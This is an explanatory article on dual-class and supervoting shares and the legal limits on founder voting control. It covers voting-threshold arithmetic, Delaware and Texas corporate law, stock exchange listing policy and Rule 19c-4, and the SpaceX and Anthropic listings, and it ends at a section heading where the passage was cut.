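# Legal limits on dual-class shares and founder voting control

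## How can a founder control a company while owning little of it?

Dual-class shares are two or more classes of common stock in the same company with different numbers of votes per share. They let a founder sell most of a company to the public and still decide the outcome of shareholder votes. Families that owned newspapers and car makers used them long before technology founders did. They now determine who holds the votes at some of the companies that train the most capable AI models. SpaceX went public in June 2026 with Elon Musk holding more than 80% of the votes and about 42% of the ownership, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also gone public by November, and that its seven co-founders together hold a bare majority of the votes on most shareholder matters.

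### What the votes decide

Directors oversee a company and appoint its chief executive. Shareholders act mainly by voting on a short list of matters. In Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest American companies, the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* requires a yearly election of directors. Unless the company's own rules differ, the candidates with the most votes win, so whoever holds more than half the votes can fill every seat that shareholders vote on together.

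The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* generally requires a proposal from the board and then a majority of all outstanding votes to change the charter, a company's highest governing document. If the change would harm the rights of one class of shares in particular, that class also votes separately, and a founder's extra votes in another class do not count in that vote. A merger also needs a majority of the outstanding stock that can vote, according to the Delaware Code.

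Whoever holds a majority of the votes can decide nearly everything. A smaller share of the votes is often enough, because many small shareholders never vote. A guest on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance said that in a company with a single class of shares, guaranteed control takes 51% of the shares and effective control takes around 30%.

Under a one-share, one-vote rule, a founder who wants 51% of the votes has to own 51% of the stock. Delaware applies this rule unless a company's charter sets a different one. Petrucci (2025) points out in *The Contractual Limits of Control* that American state law has never made the rule mandatory, and that the older common-law rule gave each shareholder one vote, however many shares that person held. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a charter create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. This permission is the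 legal basis for non-voting shares and for supervoting shares, which carry more votes than the shares sold to the public.

### The arithmetic of supervoting shares

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *k* of a company, all of it in supervoting shares with *r* votes each, and the public owns the remaining 1 − *k* in shares with one vote. The founder casts *rk* votes for every 1 − *k* that the public casts, so the founder's part of the total vote is

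*rk* / (*rk* + 1 − *k*).

This is more than one half whenever *rk* is larger than 1 − *k*, which rearranges to

*k* > 1 / (*r* + 1).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each, the most common ratio, and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%, for a majority of the votes. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares, where a founder with 91 shares casts 910 votes and the other shareholders cast 909. Lyft and Pinterest chose twenty votes per share when they listed, which lowers the threshold to 1/21, or 4.8%. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, held shares with seventy votes each, for which the threshold is 1/71, or 1.4%.

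The formula is accurate only if the founder holds every supervoting share. At listing, early investors and employees often hold some too, so the founder has fewer votes than the formula gives. But most charters convert those shares into ordinary ones when their holders sell, which raises the founder's share of the vote. In an example from Bebchuk and Kastiel, a founder and a venture capital fund each hold 10 ten-vote shares and the public holds 80 one-vote shares. The founder has 100 of 280 votes, or 36%. When the fund sells out, its shares drop to one vote each, the total falls to 190, and the founder has 53% of the votes without buying any shares. Something similar happened at Google, where the two founders' combined vote rose from 38.5% in 2004 to more than 54% in 2015 while their ownership fell from 28% to 12.9%.

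Non-voting shares push the threshold down further. If a fraction *n* of the company's equity has no vote, the public's voting shares amount to only 1 − *k* − *n*, and the founder needs

*k* > (1 − *n*) / (*r* + 1).

| Votes per founder share | Stake needed for a majority | Stake needed if half the equity has no vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
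| 20 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 70 | 1.4% | 0.7% |

Even after a company has listed, it can reduce the share of equity its founder needs to keep control. It pays all shareholders a dividend of one new non-voting share for each existing share, and the founder sells the new shares but keeps the old ones, which carry the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel give the example of a founder who needs 10% of the equity to keep control. After a one-for-one dividend, the founder needs only 5%. If the company issues ten new shares for each old one, the figure falls to 0.91%, and with fifty it falls to 0.2%.

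Snap, the owner of Snapchat, sold the public only non-voting shares when it listed in 2017. Its two founders held about 36% of the equity and 89% of the votes after the listing. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that the founders could reduce their combined stake to 2.8% of the equity and still hold a majority of the votes.

Snap went unusually far in separating votes from ownership, but other dual-class companies do it too. Bebchuk and Kastiel collected the governing documents of 122 dual-class companies that had a controller in 2017. Of these, 43% had a ten-to-one voting ratio between share classes, 8% had a higher ratio, and 19% had non-voting shares. Only 5% had a ratio below ten to one and no other way to keep control. More than 80% of the controllers could have cut their stake below 10% without losing their majority of the votes.

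### Shares with a fixed percentage of the vote

The remaining quarter of those companies set out control directly in their charters rather than relying on a voting ratio. Nearly all of them did this through board seats. At the New York Times Company, for instance, the controlling family elected 70% of the directors while owning less than 11% of the equity.

A company can also fix the percentage of the vote that a founder or founding family holds. The Ford family's stake in Ford Motor fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015, but the family held 40% of the votes throughout. Every year the company recalculates the votes on each family share to keep the total at 40%. In 2017, each share carried 36.8 votes. Comcast keeps its founding family's vote at an undilutable one-third by adjusting the votes on the public's shares instead.

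Delaware law allows a founder to control a company while owning little of it because a class's voting powers may depend on facts outside the charter, provided that the charter clearly states how those facts affect them. Palantir, the data-analysis company, used this rule to create Class F shares with a variable number of votes. *Exhibit 4.2* to one of its filings describes how that number adjusts to bring the founders' total voting power to 49.999999%, as long as they keep a minimum holding.

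The most compact form of the design is a single share. Anthropic has one that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) traced it to Palantir's model. However, a separate trust elects most of the board, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

A fixed percentage of the vote differs from supervoting stock when a company sells new shares. If a founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 with one vote each, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, or 53%. If the company then sells 20 more ordinary shares, the founder has 100 of 210 votes, or 48%, and loses the majority. A founder whose voting power is fixed at 50.1% keeps it however much stock the company issues, because the new shareholders only divide the other 49.9% among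 more people. A founder whose company must keep selling stock to pay for its growth therefore has a reason to prefer a fixed percentage.

### The wedge, and why people argue about it

The usual measure of the gap between control and ownership is the wedge, the controller's share of the votes minus their share of the ownership. If a founder owns 40% of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has 87% of the votes and the wedge is 47 percentage points. If the founder sells half of those shares and they convert to one-vote shares on sale, the founder's ownership falls to 20% but their share of the votes falls only to 71%, so the wedge widens to 51 points.

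With ten-vote shares, the wedge between a founder's share of the votes and share of the equity peaks at about 52 percentage points, when the founder owns 24% of the company. It shrinks to 41 points by the time the founder's stake falls to 9.1%, the threshold for majority control. Few investors would feel safer with the founder who owns 9.1%, so the wedge is a poor guide unless the size of the founder's stake is considered too.

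Founders want control so that they can keep their position after a bad year and pursue plans that public shareholders might cut short. Without it, some would keep their companies private or sell less stock to the public. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) adds that founders whose percentage stake has fallen usually still have most of their wealth in the company, which gives them a strong reason to want it to do well.

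Investors object that they cannot remove a founder who turns out to be wrong, or who was once right but no longer is. Bebchuk and Kastiel object to the controller's incentives, because someone with 5% of the equity bears five cents of each dollar that a bad decision costs shareholders, but may keep all of any private benefit, such as a favourable contract with another business the controller owns. Adams and Ferreira are more sympathetic to founders' visions, but concede that an arrangement that protects visionaries who are right will also protect those who are mistaken.

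### How common the structure is

Dual-class listings used to be less common in the United States. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counted 924 among the 9,253 operating companies in his sample that went public between 1980 and 2024, or 10%. In 2025, 37 of 90 companies had dual-class shares, or 41%. Among technology companies that year, 15 of 31 did.

The rise began well before 2025. Ritter's combined yearly counts give 8% for 1980 to 2016 and 26% for 2017 to 2024. The 2025 figure alone would be weak evidence of a trend, since it covers one year with ninety listings and the 2024 figure was only 22%.

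Ritter's definition is also broad. It covers any company with two or more classes of shares, whether or not a founder controls it. Adams and Ferreira use the same data but exclude some companies, including those with an "UP-C" structure, in which the earlier owners keep their stake in a partnership beneath the listed company. Their figure for 2025 is about 35%. By either measure, a company going public in the United States is now several times as likely to have unequal votes as one was in 2000.

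### Who can set limits

Legislatures that write company law have the most direct power, because their laws determine which share classes companies can issue. Delaware's legislature could cap the votes per share or forbid non-voting stock. But a company that disliked the change could reincorporate in another state, and SpaceX is already incorporated in Texas. Securities regulators, such as the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversee the sale and trading of shares. They can require companies to disclose how control works, and the SEC has also tried at times to restrict unequal voting.

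Stock exchanges decide which companies to list and on what terms. American exchanges do not limit how many votes a share can carry, but some other jurisdictions do. Index providers, which compile indexes such as the S&P 500, can exclude a company, and funds that track the index then do not need to buy its shares.

Investors can bargain over the charter before a company lists. Petrucci read 325 charters of companies with unequal voting rights and found that many contain limits on the controller. Investors can also refuse to buy shares, as the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension did with SpaceX, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX Misses the Spot for Governance-Focused Investors*. Refusing is harder for a fund that tracks the whole market. Before the listing, pension leaders in New York and California complained that they would be unable to avoid holding SpaceX because of the indexes.

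## Why do American exchanges allow unequal votes at listing but not afterwards?

Like Delaware, California and the model statute that many other states have adopted let a company's charter replace the default of one vote per share, as Petrucci notes. The limits on listed companies therefore come from the stock exchanges. American exchanges accept nearly any division of votes that a company has when it first sells shares to the public, but they do not let it cut those public shareholders' votes later. The usual defence of this distinction is that the first buyers can see what they are getting. Competition between exchanges was also a major reason for it.

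### How the New York Stock Exchange gave up its rule

In 1925 the car maker Dodge Brothers sold the public about $130 million of non-voting common stock. An investment bank controlled the company through voting stock worth about $2.25 million, while owning only 1.7% of the company. William Ripley, a Harvard economist, called non-voting stock the "crowning infamy" in a series of moves to disenfranchise investors, according to IFLR's *The revival of dual class shares*. The protests reached Congress, and in 1926 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began refusing to list companies with unequal votes, a policy it made a formal rule in 1940. It made exceptions, including Ford Motor, and by 1985 ten listed companies had unequal votes.

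The NYSE's refusal worked because investors paid more for shares they could trade there, so a company that kept unequal votes lost money. That penalty shrank as other markets grew. The American Stock Exchange had a looser standard and Nasdaq had none. In 1976, the NYSE told the computer maker Wang Laboratories that it could not list, so Wang went to the American Stock Exchange. In the 1980s, hostile takeovers gave managers a new reason to want extra votes, because a bidder cannot buy control from public shareholders when an insider has most of the votes.

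In 1984, General Motors announced a second class of common stock with half a vote per share. The NYSE balked at enforcing its rule against unequal votes on such a large company, according to the appeals court's opinion in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (Williams, 1990). In January 1985, a subcommittee of the exchange proposed allowing unequal votes on several conditions, including a maximum ratio of ten to one and approval by two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote.

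NYSE's *Proposed Rules Changes* (1986), the plan the exchange sent to the SEC, set no maximum voting ratio. A listed company could create unequal votes with the approval of a majority of its independent directors and a majority of the votes held by public shareholders. A company that already had unequal votes when it went public would need no approval. The exchange wrote that it still believed in one share, one vote, but that competition might prevent it from keeping the rule alone. Members of both houses of Congress had introduced bills in June 1985 to preserve the rule on every market, but neither became law.

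### Rule 19c-4 and the appeals court

Instead of approving the NYSE's plan, the SEC adopted Rule 19c-4 in July 1988. The rule barred exchanges from listing a company that took any action "nullifying, restricting or disparately reducing" the votes per share of its existing common shareholders. It therefore banned midstream recapitalisations, which cut the relative votes of existing public shareholders after a company has listed. Companies could still create unequal votes at their first public offering, as the SEC (1994) later confirmed.

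The ban applied even if the shareholders had voted for the change. The SEC believed that a properly run vote could still harm the people voting, because of a collective action problem. A small shareholder who spends a day studying a proposal loses that day and will almost never change the result, so many approve whatever management recommends.

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in June 1990. The court, in an opinion by Judge Stephen Williams, considered only whether the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gave the SEC the power to make the rule, not whether the rule was wise. Section 19(c) of the act lets the SEC amend an exchange's rules to ensure that the exchange is run fairly, to bring the rules into line with the act, or "otherwise in furtherance of the purposes" of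 the act. The SEC relied on the last of these grounds, so the court had to decide what the act's purposes were.

The SEC's strongest argument came from section 14, which regulates the solicitation of proxies, which authorise someone else to cast an absent shareholder's votes. The SEC said the section's purpose was fair shareholder voting, and it could point to a 1934 House report that called fair corporate suffrage an important right. Williams replied that a purpose can be framed at any level of generality, so a court must also look at the means Congress chose. Congress had mainly chosen disclosure, on the assumption that shareholders with enough information, and perhaps some help with procedure, could protect themselves by voting. Rule 19c-4 overrode the choices of fully informed shareholders in an area that Congress had left to the states.

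Williams was also concerned about how far the SEC's power would extend. If a connection with fair voting was enough to justify a rule, the SEC could use listing rules to control the independence of directors, the quorum for shareholder meetings and the approval of major transactions. It could in effect write a federal company law and enforce it by denying companies access to the stock market. When asked at the hearing which matters would be off limits, the SEC's lawyer conceded only that further steps into state company law would be harder cases.

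The court also rejected the SEC's other arguments. The act includes "the public interest" among the standards for registering an exchange, but the court read the phrase as referring to how exchanges operate, because the other standards do. The SEC also said that exchanges were competing unfairly by lowering their voting standards, and cited a 1975 amendment on the national market system. The court found that Congress wrote that amendment to improve trading and the flow of market information.

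The ruling concerned only what one statute authorised, so federal law could still regulate shareholder votes. Williams wrote that if the SEC was dissatisfied with Congress's approach, it would have to turn to Congress. The court also left open whether parts of the act that the SEC had not relied on could support a similar rule. The text of Rule 19c-4 still appears in online copies of the federal regulations, such as LegalFix's *Governing certain listing or authorization determinations by national securities exchanges and associations*, so readers who do not know about the case could think the rule is still in force.

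### The policy the exchanges adopted

After the decision, exchanges could still adopt the same limits. The NYSE had already copied Rule 19c-4 into its own standards and kept it there. The SEC's chairman then encouraged the NYSE, the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq's operator to develop a shared, somewhat looser policy, which the SEC approved in December 1994. It is now section 313 of the NYSE's Listed Company Manual and Nasdaq Rule 5640. The policy bars a company from disparately reducing or restricting the votes of existing public shareholders through any corporate action or issue of stock.

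| What a listed company wants to do | Treatment under the 1994 policy |
|---|---|
| Create a new class of supervoting shares | Barred |
| Give shares more votes the longer someone holds them | Barred |
| Cap the votes that a large shareholder can cast | Barred |
| Offer lower-vote shares in exchange for existing shares | Barred |
| Issue more shares of an existing supervoting class | Generally allowed |
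| Sell a new class with fewer votes, or none | Generally allowed |
| Issue lower-vote shares to carry out a genuine merger | Generally allowed |

The ban on exchange offers shows that the policy is meant to stop public shareholders from handing over control without anyone paying for it. Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 one-vote shares, and the company offers to swap any share for a non-voting share with a higher dividend. Accepting is sensible for a small shareholder, who gets more income and gives up a vote that would never have decided anything. If the holders of 65 shares accept and the founder does not, the founder has 57% of the 35 remaining votes.

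Listed companies can still issue new low-vote shares, because buyers know the shares carry fewer votes and existing shareholders keep all their votes. A company can therefore raise money without diluting its founder's control by selling non-voting stock, even if it had no such class when it listed.

The policy also has exemptions. Companies that already had a forbidden structure in 1994 could generally keep it. Foreign companies can do whatever their home country's law permits.

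In borderline cases the NYSE considers a change's purpose and likely effect, and it publishes its rulings without naming the companies. In 1999, one company had common shares with thirty votes each and preferred shares with one. Its controller had about 56% of the votes and would not let the company pay for acquisitions with new shares if that took him below 50%. The company proposed to swap some of his one-vote shares for new thirty-vote shares of the same market value. The policy lets a company issue more of an existing high-vote class to raise capital, but the NYSE rejected this swap because its main purpose was to entrench the controller.

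A year earlier, the NYSE had refused a company's plan to make its twenty-vote shares convertible into one-vote shares, even though the company intended to ask both classes of shareholders for approval. The twenty-vote shares were trading at about 7% less than the one-vote shares, which were easier to sell. The NYSE reasoned that public holders would convert to get the better price while the largest holder, who had just under 33% of the votes, might not, and that holder's share of the vote would then rise.

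The exchange has been more lenient when a company had a strong business reason or the controller gained nothing. In 1996 it let a company in financial distress give a new investor the right to elect most of the board for five years in return for $45 million. The company had approached more than 95 possible backers and received one proposal. In 2010 it allowed an exchange offer of a kind the policy expressly forbids, because the controller had agreed to keep his share of the votes at 76%.

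### Why a structure created just before listing escapes

A founder can take supervoting shares shortly before a company goes public because the policy protects holders of publicly traded stock, and there are none yet. The venture funds and employees who already own shares have to rely on state law and any protections they negotiated.

Under the SEC's 1994 order, an exchange will generally refuse to list a company that issued stock shortly before applying, if the issue would have broken the policy had the company already been listed. This restriction seems to be meant for companies that already have public shareholders, such as one that left an exchange to change its voting structure and then applied to return. Read literally, it would also cover most founders who arrange control just before a listing, but the same order expressly allows unequal votes in a first public offering.

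A company that lists without a supervoting class therefore cannot add one later, while a company that lists with one can keep issuing it. This gives founders who are unsure whether they will ever need control a reason to take it at the start, so the ban probably explains some of the unequal voting structures that companies now list with.

The 1994 policy also dealt with the competition that had undone the NYSE's old rule. If one of the three markets delists a company for breaking the policy, the others will not list it. Each market may set stricter terms, including for new listings, but one that did so alone would lose companies to its rivals, as the NYSE was doing in 1984.

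### Do buyers consent through the price?

The NYSE argued in 1986 that when a company already has unequal votes, the public "can assess the fact before participating". Suppose a founder is selling 60 shares that would be worth $10 each with equal votes, and buyers expect the founder's control to lower the shares' value by 5%. They pay $9.50 a share, so the founder receives $570 instead of $600 and can decide whether control is worth the $30. If the founder instead sells at $10 and takes control a year later, the price drops to $9.50 and the public loses the $30. This reasoning supports allowing unequal votes at listing and forbidding a later switch to them.

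The SEC relied on the same idea in 1994 when a Houston firefighters' pension fund asked for stronger safeguards. The fund wanted a maximum voting ratio of ten to one and a guarantee that low-vote shareholders could elect at least a quarter of the board. It also wanted those shareholders to vote on the remaining directors whenever the high-vote class fell below 12.5% of the equity. The SEC answered that investors in a dual-class company know and accept its structure when they buy its shares.

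Many of today's shareholders did not make that choice, because they hold their shares through index funds. Petrucci observes that joining an index raises demand for a company's shares. If much of the demand comes from buyers who ignore voting rights, founders pay less for control than the example suggests.

This weakens the argument from price, but I don't think it defeats it. Index funds usually buy after the listing, once the index provider has added the company, so investors who are free to refuse still set the first price. They will pay more if they expect to sell to index funds later, which shrinks the discount but does not necessarily remove it. Jay Ritter told Hoffman (2026), in *Senate takes aim, gently, at tech companies' supervoting stock*, that investors have not demanded a big discount because dual-class shares have done better than others. He may be right, but I would also expect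 a small discount if many buyers ignored votes.

A hedge fund that bids for shares in a new company can fairly be said to consent to unequal votes, but a teacher whose pension fund tracks the whole market hardly can. Even the hedge fund agrees only to the founder as he or she is at listing, and shareholders who remain twenty years later bear the loss if the founder's judgement has declined. Sunset provisions, which end the extra votes after a set time or event, are meant to deal with this problem.

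### Attempts to go further

In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other long-term investors, petitioned the NYSE and Nasdaq to list new dual-class companies only if their charters provided for a return to one share, one vote within seven years, as Compliance Week reported. Neither exchange has adopted the proposal. Board Agenda's *Limits to shareholder voting rights mooted by investors* (2018) reported the view that American markets are permissive about governance but compensate by emphasizing disclosure more.

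The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee found in the same year that the disclosure was also inadequate. According to Hoffman, the committee criticised Nike, Snap and other companies for leaving shareholders to guess how much voting power they had. Most large companies do publish the figures. Meta, for example, states that Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes and 13% of the shares.

In February 2026, Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the *Enhancing Multi-Class Share Disclosures Act*, which would make such disclosure compulsory. The bill would direct the SEC to require every company with unequal votes to disclose the percentage of voting stock and the percentage of votes held by each director, board nominee and named executive, and by anyone with 5% or more of the votes. Companies would normally include these figures in the material they send out before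 their annual meetings.

The bill would add the new duty to section 14 of the 1934 act, which the court in 1990 took to be mainly about disclosure, and would not limit anyone's votes. In a statement from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, *Gallego, Rounds Introduce Bill to Increase Transparency for Everyday Investors*, Rounds said unequal votes can be important for some companies, especially family businesses. The Council of Institutional Investors supports the bill, although the bill would require much less than the council requested in its own petitions.

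The bill's wording would understate the wedge between votes and ownership at some companies. Readers are supposed to find the wedge by subtracting the first percentage from the second, but the first percentage counts only shares that can vote for directors. Suppose a founder has 10 shares with ten votes each, and the public has 40 shares with one vote each and 50 with none. The founder owns 10% of the company and has 71% of the votes, so the wedge is 61 percentage points. Under the bill, the company would report that the founder holds 20% of the voting stock, and the wedge would appear to be 51 points. The error is largest at companies that have sold the most non-voting stock, where votes and ownership are often furthest apart.

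The House of Representatives passed a similar bill in 2023, but it stalled afterwards. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, introduced another, H.R. 3357, in May 2025 and presented it to the House as a transparency measure (Congressional Record, 2025). The House passed it on 23 July 2025 by 381 votes to 31. All the votes against came from Republicans, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, July 23rd, 2025* (2025), but 176 Republicans voted for it.

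The bill went to the Senate the next day and has made little progress there. PolicySoup's legislation-tracking page, *Enhancing Multi-Class Share Disclosures Act*, still listed it with the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In September PolicySoup listed the Gallego-Rounds bill, S. 3831, with the same committee. Another bill from May 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multi-Class Stock Company Voting Transparency Act* (2026), would require companies with unequal votes to disclose certain results of shareholder votes, but it does not limit founders' votes either. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse.

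## What can outside shareholders still do when a founder holds the votes?

Outside shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still support resolutions in protest, rely on independent directors, sue over deals that favour the founder, and sell their shares. How effective these options are depends on both state law and the company's bylaws. SpaceX has adopted bylaws that make it much harder for shareholders to bring resolutions or lawsuits.

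### Resolutions that cannot pass

Shareholder resolutions in the United States are usually advisory. Directors of an ordinary company who ignore a resolution that passed risk losing their seats at the next election, but a controlling founder can vote down the resolution and re-elect the directors.

Investors have proposed resolutions to end dual-class shares at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The resolutions fail even though between 79% and 92% of independent shareholders vote for them. Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta, so a resolution backed by 92% of the remaining 39% would get only about 36% of the total. That looks like an ordinary defeat unless Zuckerberg's votes are excluded.

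Outside shareholders at SpaceX will struggle even to bring a protest resolution to a vote. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the preliminary prospectus it filed in June 2026, describes a bylaw based on a 2025 Texas statute. A shareholder or group proposing a resolution must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months before the meeting and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Since everyone other than Musk has less than 20% of the votes, the proposer would have to solicit Musk too. The bylaw does not apply to board nominations, but Musk's votes decide those elections anyway.

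### Directors whom the founder elects

American exchanges normally require most of a company's directors to be independent, which roughly means that they have no close ties to the company or its managers. They exempt controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. According to SpaceX, a controlled company listed on Nasdaq does not need:

- a majority of independent directors
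- a nominating committee made up only of independent directors
- a compensation committee made up only of independent directors
- yearly performance evaluations of those two committees

Federal law still requires an audit committee of independent directors, who oversee the company's accounts.

The exemption makes some sense for a company whose parent owns 60% of it, because the parent bears most of the losses from a bad board. But the test depends only on voting power, so a founder with just over 9.1% of the equity in ten-vote shares also qualifies.

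SpaceX told investors that it would use some of the exemptions and did not expect its compensation and nominating committees to be fully independent. In January 2026 its board granted Musk one billion restricted shares. The shares vest only if the company reaches certain market values and a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026).

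A controlled company can still choose to have a fully independent board, but the founder would elect those directors and could replace them.

### Suing over a deal with the founder

Courts offer more protection, at least against self-dealing. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that all shareholders, including controllers, may vote in their own interest. But controllers owe the company and its other shareholders a duty of loyalty when they use their power to direct the company's actions. A controller who makes the company overpay for something the controller owns can breach that duty. A founder who sincerely pursues a disastrous strategy usually does not, because under the business judgment rule courts presume that directors acted in good faith and seldom second-guess their decisions.

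Suppose a founder owns 10% of a listed company and all of a start-up worth $300 million. The listed company buys the start-up for $500 million. The founder bears $20 million of the $200 million overpayment as a shareholder but receives all of it as the seller, for a net gain of $180 million. The listed company has a claim against the founder, but its directors are unlikely to sue the person who elected them. A shareholder can therefore bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

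Delaware courts traditionally reviewed such deals under a test called entire fairness, which required the controller to prove that both the price and the process were fair. Judges can rarely dismiss these cases early because the outcome depends on detailed facts, so even a controller who had paid a fair price could face years of expensive litigation.

Controllers tried to avoid this by letting a committee of independent directors negotiate the deal and reject it if necessary, or by making the deal conditional on a majority vote of the other shareholders. Under decisions from 1985 and 1994, either step shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiff but left the fairness test in place. In 2014 the court held that a controller who took both steps when buying out the other shareholders would get the lenient business judgment rule. In *Match* (2024), it required both steps for the lenient rule in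 any deal that gave the controller a special benefit.

Delaware's legislature overrode *Match* in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Approval by either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders is now enough to protect a controller's deal from a fairness challenge, unless the deal takes the company private.

| Steps taken in a deal that does not take the company private | After *Match* (2024) | After SB 21 (2025) |
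|---|---|---|
| Neither | Controller must prove fairness | Controller is protected only if the deal is fair |
| Independent committee only | Plaintiff must prove unfairness | Controller is protected |
| Vote of other shareholders only | Plaintiff must prove unfairness | Controller is protected |
| Both | Business judgment rule | Controller is protected |

The shareholder vote was the only step in which outsiders decided for themselves and the founder's extra votes did not count. A founder can now skip it by using a committee of as few as two members. Under the Delaware Code, the board must have judged each member to be disinterested, and the committee must know the important facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence.

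SB 21 also makes it harder to challenge the committee's members. The law presumes that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board has found the director independent of the company and the controller under exchange rules. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption, and showing that the founder nominated and elected the director is not enough on its own.

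The law also narrows who counts as a controller. Someone without a majority of the votes or the right to choose most of the board must now have at least a third of the votes, as well as managerial power, to qualify. Courts could previously find that someone with fewer votes had effective control, as one did when it ruled against Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla. The Delaware Supreme Court later restored the package because it held that cancelling it was the wrong remedy.

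The *Rutledge* case tested SB 21 soon after it passed. Clearway Energy had bought an asset connected with an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder for $117 million. A committee approved the purchase, but the public shareholders had no vote. Thomas Rutledge, one of those shareholders, alleged that the company had overpaid and that SB 21 unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to remedy it. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims and that the legislature could change the standards for deciding them. It did not rule on whether the price was fair.

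### Texas and the $53 billion plaintiff

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, lets a listed Texas company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. Delaware has no minimum. SpaceX chose the full 3%, though shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it.

Plaintiffs need 3% of SpaceX, or about 392 million of the roughly 13.08 billion shares that the prospectus shows outstanding after the offering. That is 71% of the number SpaceX planned to sell to the public. The stake was worth about $53 billion at the offering price of $135 a share. It would have cost about $63 billion at the first-day closing price of $160.95 and about $89 billion at the 16 June peak of $225.64, using share prices from the National Law Review. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* gives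 a lower figure, $37 billion, based on an earlier valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The rationale for a minimum holding is that someone with a handful of shares has little to lose if a weak lawsuit costs the company millions. But a fixed percentage is a poor screen at a very large company, because it also blocks investors with a lot to lose. At a company worth $1 billion, 3% is $30 million, which a medium-sized fund could own. At SpaceX, an investor with $10 billion at stake cannot sue unless other shareholders join.

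Plaintiffs who meet the threshold still face SB 29's presumptions that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests. According to SpaceX, a plaintiff must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. In the start-up example, proof that the company overpaid by $200 million would not be enough.

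A federal district court enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX warned investors that others might still contest the threshold.

### Compulsory arbitration and the end of class actions

Shareholders can also sue on their own behalf, most often because a company misled them about its business. A shareholder who lost $2,000 will not spend $50,000 on a case, so these claims usually proceed as class actions, in which one suit covers everyone affected. A clause that requires each shareholder to arbitrate individually, in a private process instead of court, can make small claims too expensive to pursue.

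For years the SEC kept mandatory arbitration clauses out of new listings through its control over timing. A company selling shares to the public asks the SEC to declare its registration statement effective on a chosen date, and the SEC can consider investor protection when it decides. Mondaq's *SEC Changes Course on Mandatory Issuer-Investor Arbitration Clauses* reports that the investment firm Carlyle dropped an arbitration clause during this process, and that other companies later did the same.

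The SEC reversed its position on arbitration clauses on 17 September 2025 by a vote of 3 to 1, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025). An arbitration clause no longer affects the SEC's decision on when a registration statement takes effect, as long as the company discloses the clause. The SEC based this on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which makes arbitration agreements enforceable unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. The Supreme Court had enforced agreements between brokers and their customers in the 1980s. In 2013 it enforced one in an antitrust case even though arbitrating an individual claim would cost more than the plaintiff could win. The SEC found nothing in the securities laws that required a different result.

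The SEC did not endorse these clauses or rule on whether they are valid under state law. It noted that a recent amendment to Delaware law may prohibit them, which gives companies that want such a clause a reason to incorporate elsewhere.

Many accounts of SpaceX's bylaws state that shareholders must arbitrate their securities claims. Arbitration is actually the fallback. The prospectus sets out this order:

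1. Shareholders must bring nearly all disputes in the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial cases.
2. If another court makes a final ruling that it will not transfer a case there, the case goes to arbitration.
3. If a court makes a final ruling that the case cannot go to arbitration either, it goes to the federal court in Houston.
4. If that court lacks jurisdiction, the case goes to the state district courts of Harris County, which includes Houston.

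SpaceX's bylaws forbid class actions and jury trials, whichever forum hears the case. The ban on class actions probably matters more to small shareholders than the choice of forum. SpaceX warned that pursuing a small claim could cost more than the amount at stake.

Parts of SpaceX's bylaws may be unenforceable. The Securities Exchange Act gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over claims under it, and SpaceX acknowledged that its argument for sending those claims to a state court is untested. The bylaws also do not bind the SEC, which can bring its own cases. In 2018 the SEC charged Musk with fraud over a tweet about taking Tesla private, and Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million.

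### The pension officials' letter and the case for Texas

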